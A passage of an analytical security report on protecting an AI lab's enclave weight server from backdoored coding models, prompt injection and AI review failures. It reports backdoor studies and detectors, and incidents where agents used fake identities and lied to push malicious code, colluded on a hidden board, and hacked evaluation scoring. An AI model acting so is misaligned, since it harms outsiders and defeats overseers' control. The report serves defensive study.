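CrowdStrike thinks it unlikely that DeepSeek trained the model to write insecure code. It suggests emergent misalignment as a possible explanation, in which training on one subject changes a model's behaviour on apparently unrelated ones. If the model learned to associate certain groups with something bad, it might write worse code for them without anyone intending it. CrowdStrike has no direct evidence for this explanation.

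*Chinese AI Writes Weaker Code for Beijing’s Adversaries* (Luria, October 2026) reports a similar finding. Alibaba's Qwen3-Coder was 19% more likely to produce a hackable program for a US defence contractor than for a Chinese one, and telling it to write secure code did not help. Luria's company, Hirundo, says it closed the gap by altering the model's weights. It sells that service, so it has a reason to make the problem look serious. The 19% is a relative increase, so it would raise a rate of 20%, for example, to about 24%.

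### Triggers in normally trained models

Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Securing Code Understanding*, looked for triggers in models that had learned from clean data in the usual way, and called what they found natural backdoors. They used a program that searches for variable or function names that change a model's answer, and ran it in 44 combinations of model, task and intended wrong answer.

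The search often succeeded on older, smaller models. With one of these, UniXcoder, the right name reversed the model's verdict on whether code was defective in 68% of cases on average. With two newer models, StarCoder and DeepSeek-Coder, the rates on a different task were only about 5% and 7%, although the researchers used small versions of both. Triggers that the researchers planted for comparison worked nearly every time on the defect task. The researchers attribute the effect of the names they found to biases in the training data. If a name mostly occurs in safe code, a model may associate it with safety.

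Whether these are backdoors is debatable. A determined search can find strange inputs that mislead almost any neural network, and researchers usually call such inputs adversarial examples rather than backdoors. Chen and colleagues reply that their triggers reflect real patterns in the training data. This is persuasive for ordinary names, such as one that moved a code sample containing a secret key from sixth to second place in a search. It is less persuasive for one of their main examples, a five-word name, because one of the words never occurs in the dataset for that task.

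The bigger limitation here is that the models were tested only on detecting defects and on searching for, summarizing and repairing code, not on writing new programs. An error in defect detection matters if an AI tool reviews enclave code, but the study doesn't show that a normally trained model will write vulnerabilities when its input contains a trigger.

### Does a backdoor need an author?

On this view, a model can have a backdoor that nobody planted, because the gap *g* is the same whether or not somebody planted the trigger. If an accident in the training data made a model write a flaw into the weight server 90% of the time, the lab would be in as much danger as if a spy had arranged it. The attacker only has to know the trigger, and could learn one from a published list such as CrowdStrike's.

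Neither of the hard cases meets the definition, though. DeepSeek-R1 wrote vulnerable code just over a quarter of the time with the supposed trigger and almost a fifth of the time without it. Gaps of that size can occur in a model that nobody has tampered with. On one set of artificial prompts in *Poison with Style*, the original Qwen model wrote code that let users reach forbidden files in 15.7% of completions with the trigger and 29.3% without it. That 13.6-point gap is in the wrong direction, perhaps because the two groups of prompts differed in other ways. DeepSeek-R1 has a bias that affects security, which is a good reason not to use it for some customers, but "backdoor" is too strong a word. The natural backdoors don't meet the definition because nobody has measured their effect on newly written code.

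What a lab should do next still depends on whether someone planted the trigger deliberately. Anyone who did probably knows how to exploit the resulting flaw, may have planted other triggers, and should lose access. If the trigger arose by accident, the tool is still faulty, but there is no culprit. Measuring the gap can't settle the question. A large gap tied to one obscure feature would be suspicious, but a patient attacker might prefer a small gap because it looks like bias. Proof of intent would have to come from other evidence, such as training records or the poisoned data.

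As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have shown publicly that a deployed coding model carries a deliberate backdoor. The closest evidence comes from findings of bias, such as those about DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-Coder, and from research on what attackers could do. For example, Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues (2026) describe in *Trained to betray* how poisoned datasets and model files can lead a coding agent to run an attacker's program. Matsuoka, whose review covers evidence up to 5 August 2026, warns against treating such demonstrations as evidence that any particular released model is malicious. The lack of a confirmed case is only mildly reassuring, because outsiders can't inspect the weights of most commercial models, and a flaw from a backdoor looks like an ordinary mistake to anyone who doesn't know the trigger.

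### Finding a backdoor without the trigger

Reading samples of a model's output is a poor way to find a backdoor, because the output looks normal until the trigger appears in the input. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tests a method that searches for phrases similar to the trigger. On a model with a simple planted backdoor, the method found such phrases. None of them activated the backdoor, but they would give an inspector a rough idea of where to look.

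CodeScan, the tool in the paper on vulnerability-oriented scanning, is for customers who can query a model but can't see its weights. They don't need to know the trigger, but they must specify which types of flaw worry them and supply ordinary prompts in which each flaw could occur.

1. It adds a possible first word of the answer to each prompt and lets the model continue.
2. It compares the structure of the continuations, ignoring details such as variable names.
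3. If the same structure keeps appearing, a language model checks it for the specified flaw.
4. If the flaw is there, the tool reports the model as poisoned.

CodeScan detects poisoned models by relying on their tendency to complete the planted code when given the start of it, even without the trigger. An older scanner used the same idea but required identical wording. It recovered the planted code in only 42.9% of 84 poisoned models, even when given the first word. CodeScan correctly classified more than 97% of 117 models in a test covering four attacks and three well-known types of flaw.

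To use CodeScan for enclave work, a lab would first have to extend it with prompts for flaws such as trusting data from the host. A missing attestation check might be harder to find than a dangerous function call, because the flaw is an omission. The scanner may also flag an unpoisoned model that makes the same mistake every time, although a lab would want to know about that too.

Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) describes a scanner that needs the model's files but no knowledge of the trigger or the planted behaviour. It relies on three signs of a backdoor: the model tends to output parts of its poisoned training data when prompted in a certain way, shows unusual attention patterns on the trigger, and often reacts to an incomplete version of it. According to Matsuoka, the scanner detected 36 of 41 backdoored models and raised no false alarms on 13 clean ones.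 With so few clean models, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 20%.

Microsoft says its scanner works best when the trigger always produces the same response, and that it has more difficulty with open-ended insecure code. The result of 36 out of 41 therefore probably overstates how well the scanner would do on a model that writes a different flaw in each program, which is the most important case for the weight server.

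Another option is to monitor the model's internal activity. Anthropic did this with probes, simple formulas that compute a score from that activity after the model has received a prompt and before it answers. The researchers derived the probes from generic questions, such as whether the model was doing something dangerous, so they did not need to know the trigger or the planned harm. On the *Sleeper Agents* models, the probe scored a randomly chosen triggered prompt higher than a randomly chosen untriggered one more than 99% of the time.

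The 99% result may not generalize. The best of 1,000 random formulas scored 95.3%, which suggests that the trigger caused an unusually obvious change in these models' internal activity, and Anthropic says that its way of inserting the backdoor may be responsible. *Poison with Style* plots its model's internal activity and shows little separation between triggered and untriggered prompts. It doesn't test a probe, and a plot can hide a difference that a probe would find, but the plot is a reason to doubt that a probe would reach 99% on that attack. A probe also can't show in advance that a model has no backdoor, because it has nothing to detect until the trigger appears.

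### Removing a backdoor

A lab that suspects a backdoor can retrain the model without finding the trigger, if Easley and Farquhar's method works as well elsewhere as it did in their tests. The lab needs the model's weights and has to guess what kind of harm the attacker wanted, such as insecure code. It then plants a practice backdoor that causes the same kind of harm, and trains the model to interpret prompts containing the practice trigger as ordinary ones. In alternate rounds, part of the model searches for new internal routes to the bad behaviour, and the training closes those too.

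The method reduced insecure code under the real trigger by 73.0% in Gemma 2 9B and 63.2% in Llama 3.1 8B. For Gemma, that brought insecure code down to the level of a model with no backdoor. The best competing method reduced it by 11.6% and 8.8%. The training examples didn't include JavaScript, the language of the final test. General ability fell by less than one percent. Without the alternating rounds, the reduction in Gemma was only 4.9%, so the search seems to be essential.

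The method was tested on small models with one type of code backdoor, triggered by a stated year as in *Sleeper Agents*. Nobody seems to have tried it on a trigger like the one in *Poison with Style*. There is little reason to expect the method to work if the defender guesses the wrong kind of harm.

### Testing the model on the enclave's own code

For the weight server, a lab only needs to test for triggers that appear in the program or its surroundings, because only those could set off a backdoor there. The lab would give the model the same tasks in the real repository, with its real names and settings, and in a neutral copy, then compare how often the model writes vulnerabilities in each. CrowdStrike likewise advises companies to test a coding tool in the environment where they will use it and not to rely on general benchmarks.

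A large gap in flaw rates between the real repository and the copy would show up after a few tasks. At the rates *Poison with Style* reports for input validation, 20 tasks would give about 18 flawed answers in the real repository and one in the copy. Reliably detecting a gap as small as DeepSeek-R1's would take about 400 answers from each. Graders also have to recognize the flaws, which is difficult in enclave code. But the lab gets many chances to catch one, and a single planted flaw that a grader identifies with certainty would be enough to start an investigation.

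The test covers only triggers that are present when it is run. A trigger might be a future date, and Matsuoka notes that with agents it might be in a tool's description or build up over several turns of a conversation. An insider who knows the trigger could also add it to the repository after the test, perhaps in a harmless-looking comment.

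## Coding agents that are hijacked or act beyond their task

A coding agent can put a flaw into the weight server even if its model has no backdoor and normally writes good code. An agent often acts without a person approving each step, using whatever permissions the lab has given it. Someone who can influence the agent can therefore use those permissions without having them personally. An agent can also misuse its permissions without outside influence if it treats a restriction as just another obstacle to finishing the task.

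### Instructions hidden in what an agent reads

An agent that has to reduce failed start-ups might read the weight server's code, its error logs, a library's documentation and bug reports from that library's users. The model receives all of this as text, along with the developer's request. If a bug report contains a sentence addressed to AI tools, the model has to treat it as part of the report and not as an order. Prompt injection occurs when an AI tool follows instructions hidden in material it reads. SQL injection similarly exploits database programs that fail to separate commands from data. Well-written database programs separate them by fixed rules, but language models have no equivalent rule. Model developers train them to ignore such instructions, which makes them less likely to obey but doesn't rule it out.

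Security engineers call a program in this position a confused deputy, because it uses its own authority to do what someone without that authority wants. For example, a person who can't change the weight server's code could write a bug report that leads an agent with that access to change it.

An attacker doesn't need the agent to obey often. Suppose an agent ignores 99% of planted instructions (an invented figure), and it comes across 100 of them in a year. If the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one works is

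1 − 0.99^100 ≈ 0.63, or 63%.

Real attempts are not independent, because a model that ignores an instruction once will probably ignore the same wording again. This lowers the figure, but attackers can raise it by learning from their failures.

Prompt injection is much more flexible than poisoning training data, because an injected instruction can refer to code written after the model was trained, if the attacker knows something about that code. Testing the model for backdoors doesn't help against prompt injection, because the attack doesn't change the model.

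CVE-2025-53773 is a well-known vulnerability in GitHub Copilot. Hidden text in a project could cause Copilot's agent to run an attacker's commands on the developer's computer without the developer's approval. Security researchers reported the flaw, and Microsoft, which owns GitHub, released a fix in August 2025. The fix blocked this method of attack but couldn't guarantee that the model would ignore other injected instructions.

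### Extensions installed beside the agent

Many coding agents run inside an editor that accepts extensions, and an extension can often read a developer's files and start programs. In July 2025, an attacker added an instruction to an official release of the editor extension for Q, Amazon's coding assistant, telling the agent to delete the user's files and cloud resources. Amazon withdrew the release and said that no customer lost anything because an error in the attacker's code had stopped it from working. Users had installed the genuine extension, and the failure was in how Amazon controlled its own code and releases, which is also where an enclave build is most exposed.

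An attacker can also impersonate a coding agent. Arghire (2026), in *Malicious Claude Code Extension Served in Cursor Supply Chain Attack*, reported in November that somebody had published a fake Claude Code extension in the marketplace of Cursor, an AI code editor. The extension collected information about the computer and tried to open a connection to give the attacker access. It was ordinary malware, and the attacker did not need to deceive any model.

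*AI Coding Tools Now a Prime Target for Threat Actors, Google Warns* (Coker, 2026) summarizes a broader warning that Google's threat researchers gave on 8 September 2026. They say that the rapid adoption of AI coding tools contributed to several large attacks on software suppliers in 2025 and early 2026. One criminal group, which Google calls UNC6780, compromised packages on the software registries PyPI, npm and Docker Hub. Its malware steals credentials from automated build systems, and the group has used these credentials to publish compromised package versions that pass automated trust checks. The malware also plants or alters files in the project folders that coding assistants use.

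Google adds that faster development with AI has "likely" led developers to scrutinize third-party packages less. That is plausible, but Coker's summary includes no measurements to support it.

UNC6780 sells stolen logins for AI tools, which is very different from stealing a lab's model weights. The same Google report also describes attacks closer to weight theft. In the second quarter of 2026, extortion groups stole AI models and source code from companies in several industries, and a Chinese state group targeted AI research at North American institutions. Some attackers who target developers' tools may also be interested in models.

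### An agent that attacked a real open-source project

The most serious public case of an agent exceeding its task involved no hijacking. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, was running agents through a hacking exercise that required them to find protected data on a simulated network. UK AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs with seven models. In 10 of the runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet, aimed at real people and organizations. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other 2.

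In the worst run, a Mythos 5 agent tried to get malicious code merged into a real open-source project. It had wrongly concluded that the project's software would update itself on a machine inside the exercise, according to The Hacker News' *Claude Mythos 5 Tried to Backdoor a Real Open-Source Project in Testing* (2026). The agent kept trying for 34 hours, used fake identities to press the maintainer for approval, and denied it when another user publicly warned that the code was malicious. The maintainer refused the change, and UK AISI has found no resulting harm.

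The totals of 17 and 2 actions compare the models poorly because one agent's long effort produced most of them, so counting runs is better.

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 (21%) |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 (3%) |
| The other five models together | 44 | 0 |

The figure of nine runs comes from Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). Even these percentages need caution because, as The Hacker News points out, UK AISI hasn't shown that it tested the two models under matching conditions. The runs also weren't independent, since one agent left behind accounts and files with instructions for reusing them, and later agents found and used them.

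UK AISI made the behaviour easier by allowing internet access and switching off the developers' misuse filters, which it did to see what the models could do at their most capable. In some runs, a mistake in the task description also made the challenge appear to have no solution within the rules. This mistake can't be the whole explanation, because agents with the correct instructions sometimes did the same thing. UK AISI stresses that no agent broke out of its sandbox (the sealed-off environment in which it ran) or tried to.

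The instructions also did not tell the agents to leave outsiders alone. UK AISI says such an instruction had not previously seemed necessary for models with alignment training, which is supposed to make a model respect the intended limits of a task. The security writer Bruce Schneier read the published prompt and concluded in *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges* that the models had found loopholes without breaking any rules.

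It is also unclear what the agent believed was real. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* describes a passage of reasoning in which the agent judged GitHub, which hosts the project, more likely to be real than simulated. The agent still seems to have treated the developers as part of the exercise. In four other incidents that Anthropic disclosed, by contrast, Claude had been told that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the real internet.

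UK AISI arranged for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, to review its incident independently. By November it was giving METR the transcripts, but METR doesn't appear to have published any findings from them yet.

### Facts, rules and the agent's excuses

UK AISI then tested whether Mythos 5 would have stopped if it had known more about the maintainer. A model can process only so much text at once, so on a long task, software periodically replaces the record of its work with a shorter summary. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) took one such summary from just before the agent submitted the malicious code and added facts suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise. They let the model continue from the edited summary in a simulation, and separately asked it whether the attack would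 be acceptable.

When the researchers added about four facts, Mythos 5 usually answered that the attack would harm a real person and was out of bounds, but it attacked in every run even with 16 added facts. When they also added a section explicitly prohibiting the attack, the model attacked in 3 of 25 runs.

This partly supports Schneier's reading, since an explicit rule prevented most of the attacks that plain facts had not prevented. But three attacks in 25 is still a lot for such a clear rule. The rule might have worked better in the original instructions, where developers normally put such limits, but the researchers did not test it there.

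Five of the six other models in this experiment also attacked in many runs, although they too said, when asked, that doing so would cause real harm. This gap between the models' answers and their actions depends partly on how the question is worded. When they were asked only whether the maintainer was real, the gap was clear in just three models, including Mythos 5. Still, an agent's answers are a poor guide to whether it will respect a limit during a long task, so labs should test this by watching it do one.

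Järviniemi and colleagues suspect that Mythos 5 engaged in motivated reasoning, tending to reach whatever conclusion let it carry on. When they asked models whether the maintainer was real, they found many invalid arguments that the maintainer was simulated but no invalid arguments that the maintainer was real. In one, Mythos 5 inferred that the maintainer was an AI agent because the project contained a file of instructions for Claude, although a human developer who uses Claude would have the same file. The researchers think training that rewards finished tasks may be the cause, but they had no access to the training records, and a model's written reasoning may not reflect what drives its behaviour.

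If they are right, monitoring is harder because a monitor that reads an agent's reasoning will find a justification there and may accept it. Järviniemi and colleagues cite Anthropic's analysis of an earlier Mythos 5 incident, according to which the company's after-the-fact monitor would probably have missed the behaviour for this reason.

The researchers ran eight models through 100 simulated hacking exercises to find out how common the behaviour is. Each exercise had a permitted target, and the agent started with a summary of failed attempts to reach it. The table shows the share of runs in which each model tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider, and the main reason stated in its reasoning when it did not.

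| Model | Tried to deliver malicious code, % | Main reason when it did not |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60 | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32 | Harmful or out of bounds |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8 | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7 | Harmful or out of bounds |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1 | Harmful or out of bounds |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3 | Harmful or out of bounds |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0 | Harmful or out of bounds |
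| GPT-5.5 | 0 | Practical obstacles |

The last column matters as much as the percentages. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 5.5 both scored zero, but GPT-5.5 mostly stopped because the attack looked too difficult, so it might attack more often if the attack were easier. OpenAI's newer models attacked more often than GPT-5.5, as UK AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) had already reported in September. However, in 89% of runs, GPT-6 Astra's reasoning included a statement that the results it received were fabricated, so its 32% attack rate may not be a good estimate of how often it would attack real people.

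Anthropic's newer models attacked far less often than Mythos 5, which may be a real improvement. But they were also much more likely to suspect an alignment test, and Järviniemi and colleagues can't separate the two explanations. Mythos 5.1's rate of 0.3% implies about 300 runs or more. Even if it didn't suspect a test, a model that never attacked in 300 runs could still have a true attack rate of up to about 1%.

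### Agents on OpenAI's own computers

UK AISI's agents attacked strangers. In another incident that July, agents got into the computers of the company that was testing them.

During a hacking evaluation at OpenAI, agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Two METR staff and a contractor from Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, investigated on OpenAI's premises. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) finds that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated from one another, communicated on an unsanctioned message board, and that about 700 joined the attack. The attack seemed aimed mainly at finding out how the evaluation was scored. Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, adds in a summary of the report that the agents developed a way to cheat on the evaluation within four hours, then spent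 days working on getting the scoring system to accept it.

The events of 19 July are the most directly relevant to insider risk. According to OpenAI's account, which the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *AI #195* (November 2026), five agents built on other agents' work, ran commands on OpenAI's research computers, changed evaluation settings and retrieved private grading code. METR concentrated on 7 to 13 July, so there is less independent evidence about the 19th.

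OpenAI had put these agents to work on its systems but had not given them permission to change those settings or read that code, so they were not quite insiders in the sense that matters for an enclave. An agent that a lab uses on the weight server would already have permission to edit the server's code.

The evaluation settings help determine whether an agent's work counts as a success, much as the enclave's list of approved measurements determines whether an image gets the key. A lab that lets an agent deploy the weight server should assume that the agent may try to change the list if the image is rejected.

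### An agent at work on the weight server

None of these cases involved enclave code, and UK AISI's and OpenAI's agents had all been told to hack something. Järviniemi and colleagues say that their results come only from cybersecurity exercises and may not apply to other work. UK AISI also reports no clear sign of similar activity outside testing. The 60% and 21% figures are therefore almost no help in estimating how often an agent would overstep while repairing a retry function.

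The habit of pushing past obstacles could carry over, though. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) argues that the incident matters beyond testing because people increasingly give models long tasks without supervision. An enclave is full of deliberate obstacles. Suppose an agent has to get a new version of the weight server running, but the key service won't release the key because nobody has approved the new measurement. The agent should stop and ask, but it could instead approve the measurement itself or loosen the check that causes the refusal. Either change would let the server start, and the agent could make it without having any interest in the weights.

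This example is hypothetical, and the damage would depend on what the lab had allowed the agent to do.

| The agent may | A hijacked or overreaching agent could | What could still stop the flaw |
|---|---|---|
| Read the code and propose changes | Propose a flawed change | Review, and refusal to approve the measurement |
| Also run the official build | Produce an image that differs from the reviewed source | Someone else's build from the same source, if the build is reproducible |
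| Also edit the list of approved measurements | Approve an image that nobody has examined | Nothing before the key service releases the key |

An outsider would find it harder to hijack this agent than one that works on a public project, because strangers can't post bug reports in a private repository. The agent may still read web pages, error messages and the documentation of every library the program uses. Having few dependencies helps here too, since it gives the agent reason to read text from fewer strangers. It doesn't protect against a colleague who can write to the repository and wants the agent to do something the colleague isn't allowed to do.

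The fake Cursor extension and UNC6780's malware were meant to obtain access and credentials, and the instruction in Amazon's extension was meant to destroy files. None of these attackers tried to make an agent write a subtle flaw into a particular program. For the weight server, a hijacked agent, like a malicious package, is more likely to lead to a stolen login than to a subtle flaw in the code.

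In UK AISI's case, a person stopped the attack by reading the code and rejecting it. UK AISI acknowledges that in several cases the margin was narrow and depended on human vigilance. Fake accounts also pressured a maintainer before the XZ Utils backdoor of 2024, and in that case the malicious code made it into the software. The maintainer in UK AISI's 2026 case had reason to be suspicious, because the change came from a stranger and a bystander had called it malicious. A change to the weight server from the lab's own agent would arrive under a familiar name, probably among many good changes, and the reviewer would have no such warning.

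## AI review of enclave and firmware code

AI tools can also review code that people and other tools propose for the weight server. They can read every change in full, however many arrive in a day, and have already found serious flaws in the kind of firmware that enclaves depend on.

"AI review" can mean three tasks: searching existing code for accidental flaws (bug hunting), deciding whether a proposed change is safe to merge (change review), or searching for a flaw that its author has tried to hide (sabotage detection). The best-known successes come from bug hunting, and they are poor evidence that a tool can detect sabotage.

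Suppose a program has 20 accidental flaws, and a tool has an independent 30% chance of finding each one. The chance that it finds at least one is

1 − 0.7^20 ≈ 0.999, or 99.9%.

The tool's maker can then truthfully announce that it found a serious flaw. But if an insider adds another flaw that is just as hard to find, the tool will miss it 70% of the time. An insider will presumably pick one that is harder to find than average.

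### What Gemini found in Intel's TDX module

The TDX module is Intel's firmware for keeping a protected virtual machine separate from the host. If the weight server runs on a TDX machine, a flaw in this module can expose the weights even if the lab's own code has no flaws. Swidowski, Moghimi and colleagues reviewed version 1.5 of the module for Google, with Intel's help, in *Security Assessment of Intel TDX with support for Live Migration* (2026). The module had grown by 34,862 lines since version 1.0, about 8,000 of them tables and definitions. Much of the new code supports live migration, which moves a running virtual machine from one computer to another.

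The team found five vulnerabilities, and Intel has since fixed all of them. Valamehr (2026) gives Intel's account in *Safeguarding Foundational Technologies* and reports another 35 weaknesses, bugs and suggested improvements.

| Vulnerability | Severity, out of 10 | What an attacker could get | Gemini's stated role |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2025-30513 | 7.9 | Everything in a migrating virtual machine | None |
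| CVE-2025-32007 | 4.4 | Parts of the TDX module's memory | None |
| CVE-2025-27572, CVE-2025-32467 and CVE-2025-27940 | 4.1 each | Parts of the TDX module's memory, inferred from side effects | Flagged the code, which people then checked |

The most serious flaw let a hostile host interrupt a migration and make the virtual machine debuggable, which gave the host access to all of the machine's memory. By then the virtual machine could already have passed attestation and received its secrets, so the host could have obtained the key even if the key service had made no mistakes. Only virtual machines that allow migration were vulnerable. An attestation shows whether a machine allows it, so a lab can withhold the key from any that does. Google had never enabled live migration for its customers.

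The three mildest flaws involve speculative execution, in which a processor predicts the result of a check and continues before the check finishes. If the prediction is wrong, the processor discards the work it did, but that work can leave traces that an attacker can measure. Google's Gemini model searched for code with this weakness.

1. People described the pattern and wrote scripts that cut the code into pieces, because the whole module and its specification exceeded Gemini's input limit.
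2. Gemini examined 97 functions, at about three minutes each, which took five hours in total.
3. It produced about 200 reports.
4. People spent about three days removing duplicates, which made up almost half of the reports, and false alarms. That left 16.

Intel had already protected nine of the 16 places. Two more would be exploitable only on different hardware. The other five were new, and Intel assigned them three vulnerability numbers because some had the same cause.

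About 2.5% of the reports led to something new. That rate is low, but finding three vulnerabilities in a component this important was worth three days of checking. Conventional tools did worse. Frama-C, an established analyser, raised several memory-safety warnings about the same code, all of them false.

The claim that AI found vulnerabilities in TDX is therefore true of the three mildest ones. Swidowski and colleagues don't say how they found the flaw that allows full compromise. That flaw depends on two functions that are each fairly reasonable alone. One can stop halfway and resume later, and the other changes some settings before it fails. Gemini examined functions one at a time, which probably made such a combination hard for it to notice.

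Gemini also made some smaller contributions. It and the human reviewers independently found a bug that exists only in debug builds of the module. When the reviewers noticed another mistake while comparing the two versions, Gemini helped by looking for the same mistake elsewhere.

Many false alarms arose because Gemini misunderstood who the attacker was. For example, it reported leaks of memory that the host could already read. Models that write enclave code can make a similar mistake by trusting a host they should treat as hostile. Other false reports were slow to reject because they resembled mistakes a human reviewer might make. Gemini also tended to stick to its conclusions within a conversation, so the team checked each report in a fresh one.

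These figures give some information about false alarms but almost none about missed flaws. Gemini flagged nine places that Intel had already protected, which shows that it could recognize the pattern, but calculating a detection rate would require knowing how many other protected places it missed. The model was Gemini 2.5 Pro, which is old by late 2026, so newer models may well do better.

### An 18-year-old flaw in server firmware

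A computer's firmware runs before its operating system. Most server firmware is based on an open-source project called EDK II, according to Anthropic's *Finding and fixing an 18-year-old vulnerability in server firmware* (2026). The article describes a flaw, CVE-2026-97631, in the driver that lets a machine load its operating system over a network. The Hacker News' *Google and Anthropic AI Found an 18-Year-Old UEFI Flaw* (2026) traces the flaw to a length calculation from April 2008. An attacker who can reach a machine while it boots over the network can crash it. If the attacker also knows the exact firmware version, they can run their own code before the operating system loads.

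People had many chances to notice the mistake. *Anthropic's AI Found an 18-Year-Old Critical Flaw Hiding in Server Firmware* (Faisal, 2026) reports that maintainers revised the code four times, auditors reviewed it, and fuzzing projects, which bombard a program with malformed input, targeted it. The security company Quarkslab described nine other flaws in the same networking package in January 2024 but missed this one. The package has had no designated maintainer since mid-2023.

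Google's firmware team found the flaw in May 2026 with a review system built on Gemini. The system cross-checks possible flaws, removes duplicates and tests whether an attacker could reach the code before an engineer sees the report. In the TDX review, people had done much of this filtering by hand. Google's engineers then used the flaw to start an unsigned operating system on a machine where Secure Boot, which is meant to prevent this, was enabled.

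An unreleased Anthropic model found the same flaw in early September, working only from the code. It also wrote a fix, tests, patches for older versions and rules for detecting attacks. Anthropic's researchers checked these before sending the fix to the maintainers. The EDK II project published its advisory on 22 October and rated the flaw 9.5 out of 10.

Two companies with different models and tools found the same flaw within four months, after people had missed it for 18 years. This is strong evidence that AI bug hunting now finds flaws that ordinary review misses. But it is only one flaw, in a neglected package where a search was likely to find something. Companies also tend to publicize what their models find, and any flaw that every model missed is still unknown.

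### Whether enclaves contain the same firmware

If an attacker used this flaw to take over a physical server, the weight server should in principle be safe, because TDX is designed to protect a virtual machine from a hostile host, including the host's firmware.

A confidential virtual machine also has its own firmware, which runs inside the TEE. This firmware also often comes from EDK II, through a version for virtual machines called OVMF, which has variants for Intel's and AMD's TEEs. The network-boot driver is optional, so a lab has to check whether its own image contains it.

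If the driver is present and in use, the flaw is more dangerous on a confidential virtual machine than on a physical server. The attacker has to reach the machine while it boots and know which firmware it runs. The host of a virtual machine can normally do both, because it controls the network and loads the firmware. Exploiting the flaw would let the attacker's code run inside the enclave, while the measurement of the original image would still match the approved one. Nobody appears to have demonstrated this attack on a confidential virtual machine. The weight server has no obvious need to boot over a network, so the lab can leave the driver out.

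### Checking a change before it is merged

A team hunting for bugs can spend three days on 200 doubtful reports because it only does so once. A change reviewer has to give a verdict on every change, so false alarms add up.

Suppose an AI reviewer flags 90% of dangerous changes and 5% of sound ones, and one change in 1,000 is dangerous. (These figures are invented.) Among 100,000 changes, it would flag 90 of the 100 dangerous ones and 4,995 sound ones, so fewer than 2% of its alarms would be real. Developers will soon start to dismiss alarms that are so often false.

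The same reviewer would work much better on the weight server. If that program changes 50 times a year, the reviewer would raise two or three false alarms, and somebody could investigate each one properly. A lab could choose a more sensitive setting for enclave code than anyone would tolerate elsewhere.

No public study appears to report both a detection rate and a false-alarm rate for AI reviewers of changes to enclave code. The nearest evidence in the user studies comes from Mousavi and colleagues, who asked Copilot to improve developers' code. It fixed almost all the insecure TLS versions but fewer than half of the missing name checks. This small result suggests that a model may notice a bad setting more easily than a missing line. That would be a serious weakness in enclave review, where the only flaw may be a missing attestation check.

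An AI reviewer also needs to read more than the changed lines. The worst TDX flaw came from the way a function for importing virtual machines interacted with an ordinary set-up function, so a reviewer who read only the import function might have found nothing wrong. The whole TDX module was just over a million tokens, slightly more than Gemini 2.5 Pro could read at once. The lab's own part of the weight server should be much smaller, so an AI reviewer could probably read all of it each time a line changes.

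### Flaws that somebody meant to hide

A reviewer's success rate on accidental flaws is likely to overstate its success against sabotage, because someone who plants a flaw may know which tools the lab uses and what they tend to miss, and can choose the flaw accordingly.

There is some direct evidence that hidden flaws can get past AI reviewers. The attack cited in the CodeScan paper did so, and Chen, Sun and colleagues often reversed a small, older model's verdict by choosing the right name for a variable or function. Such names rarely worked on newer models, so this weakness may be fading, though the newer models were tested on a different task. An AI reviewer may also overlook the same flaws as the AI tool that wrote the change.

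The EDK II result gives some reason for optimism. An insider who wants a flaw to pass as an honest mistake has to pick one that an honest programmer could have made, and models are getting good at finding those. A flaw like the one from 2008, which survived years of expert attention, would once have been an excellent choice but would be much riskier now. AI review therefore probably makes sabotage harder, although nobody has measured by how much for enclave code.

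A convincing test of an AI reviewer would use a real enclave program. People who know how the reviewer works would write flawed changes and mix them with sound ones, and the researchers would count both missed flaws and false alarms. A test on randomly chosen flaws would be easier to run, but it would come closer to measuring how well the reviewer finds ordinary bugs than how well it catches deliberate sabotage.

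The reviewer doesn't have to decide whether a flaw was deliberate, because the lab should reject the change either way. But a planted flaw looks like an honest mistake, so the person who planted it can usually try again after a rejection.

### People reading what AI writes

Google's TDX review is a good indication of how long careful human review takes. The report has five authors, and the work with Intel lasted five months. At an assumed 200 lines an hour, just reading the new code once would take one person

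34,862 / 200 ≈ 174 hours,

or more than four working weeks. Microsoft and Intel have also reviewed version 1.5 and found several vulnerabilities, so even an expert review of this length can't be expected to find everything.

A lab where AI writes most of the code can't examine all of it closely. Chen and Stratton's records show that reviews slowed after firms adopted coding agents, but not which flaws the reviewers missed. A high approval rate could therefore mean either that the AI's code is good or that the reviewers have stopped reading it.

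When Anthropic monitors its own agents' behaviour, a person sees only about one in 2,000 of the transcripts that its monitor flags. A company that reviewed code in the same way would depend almost entirely on the AI's judgement of what deserves attention.

Most studies of the flaws people miss in AI-generated code look at the developer who asked for it, not a separate reviewer. Oh and colleagues gave developers a poisoned code-generation tool, and most of them accepted the flawed code it produced. A reviewer might do better because they have less interest in finishing the task. The maintainer in the UK AISI incident, for example, refused the malicious change.

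An AI reviewer could also make the human reviewer less careful. Its approval might give the same false confidence that the assistant gave participants in Perry's study, though that study didn't test AI reviewers. A lab could avoid the problem by having the human reviewer reach a verdict before seeing the AI's. This would be too slow for most code, but not for a program that changes 50 times a year.

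### The same tools in attackers' hands

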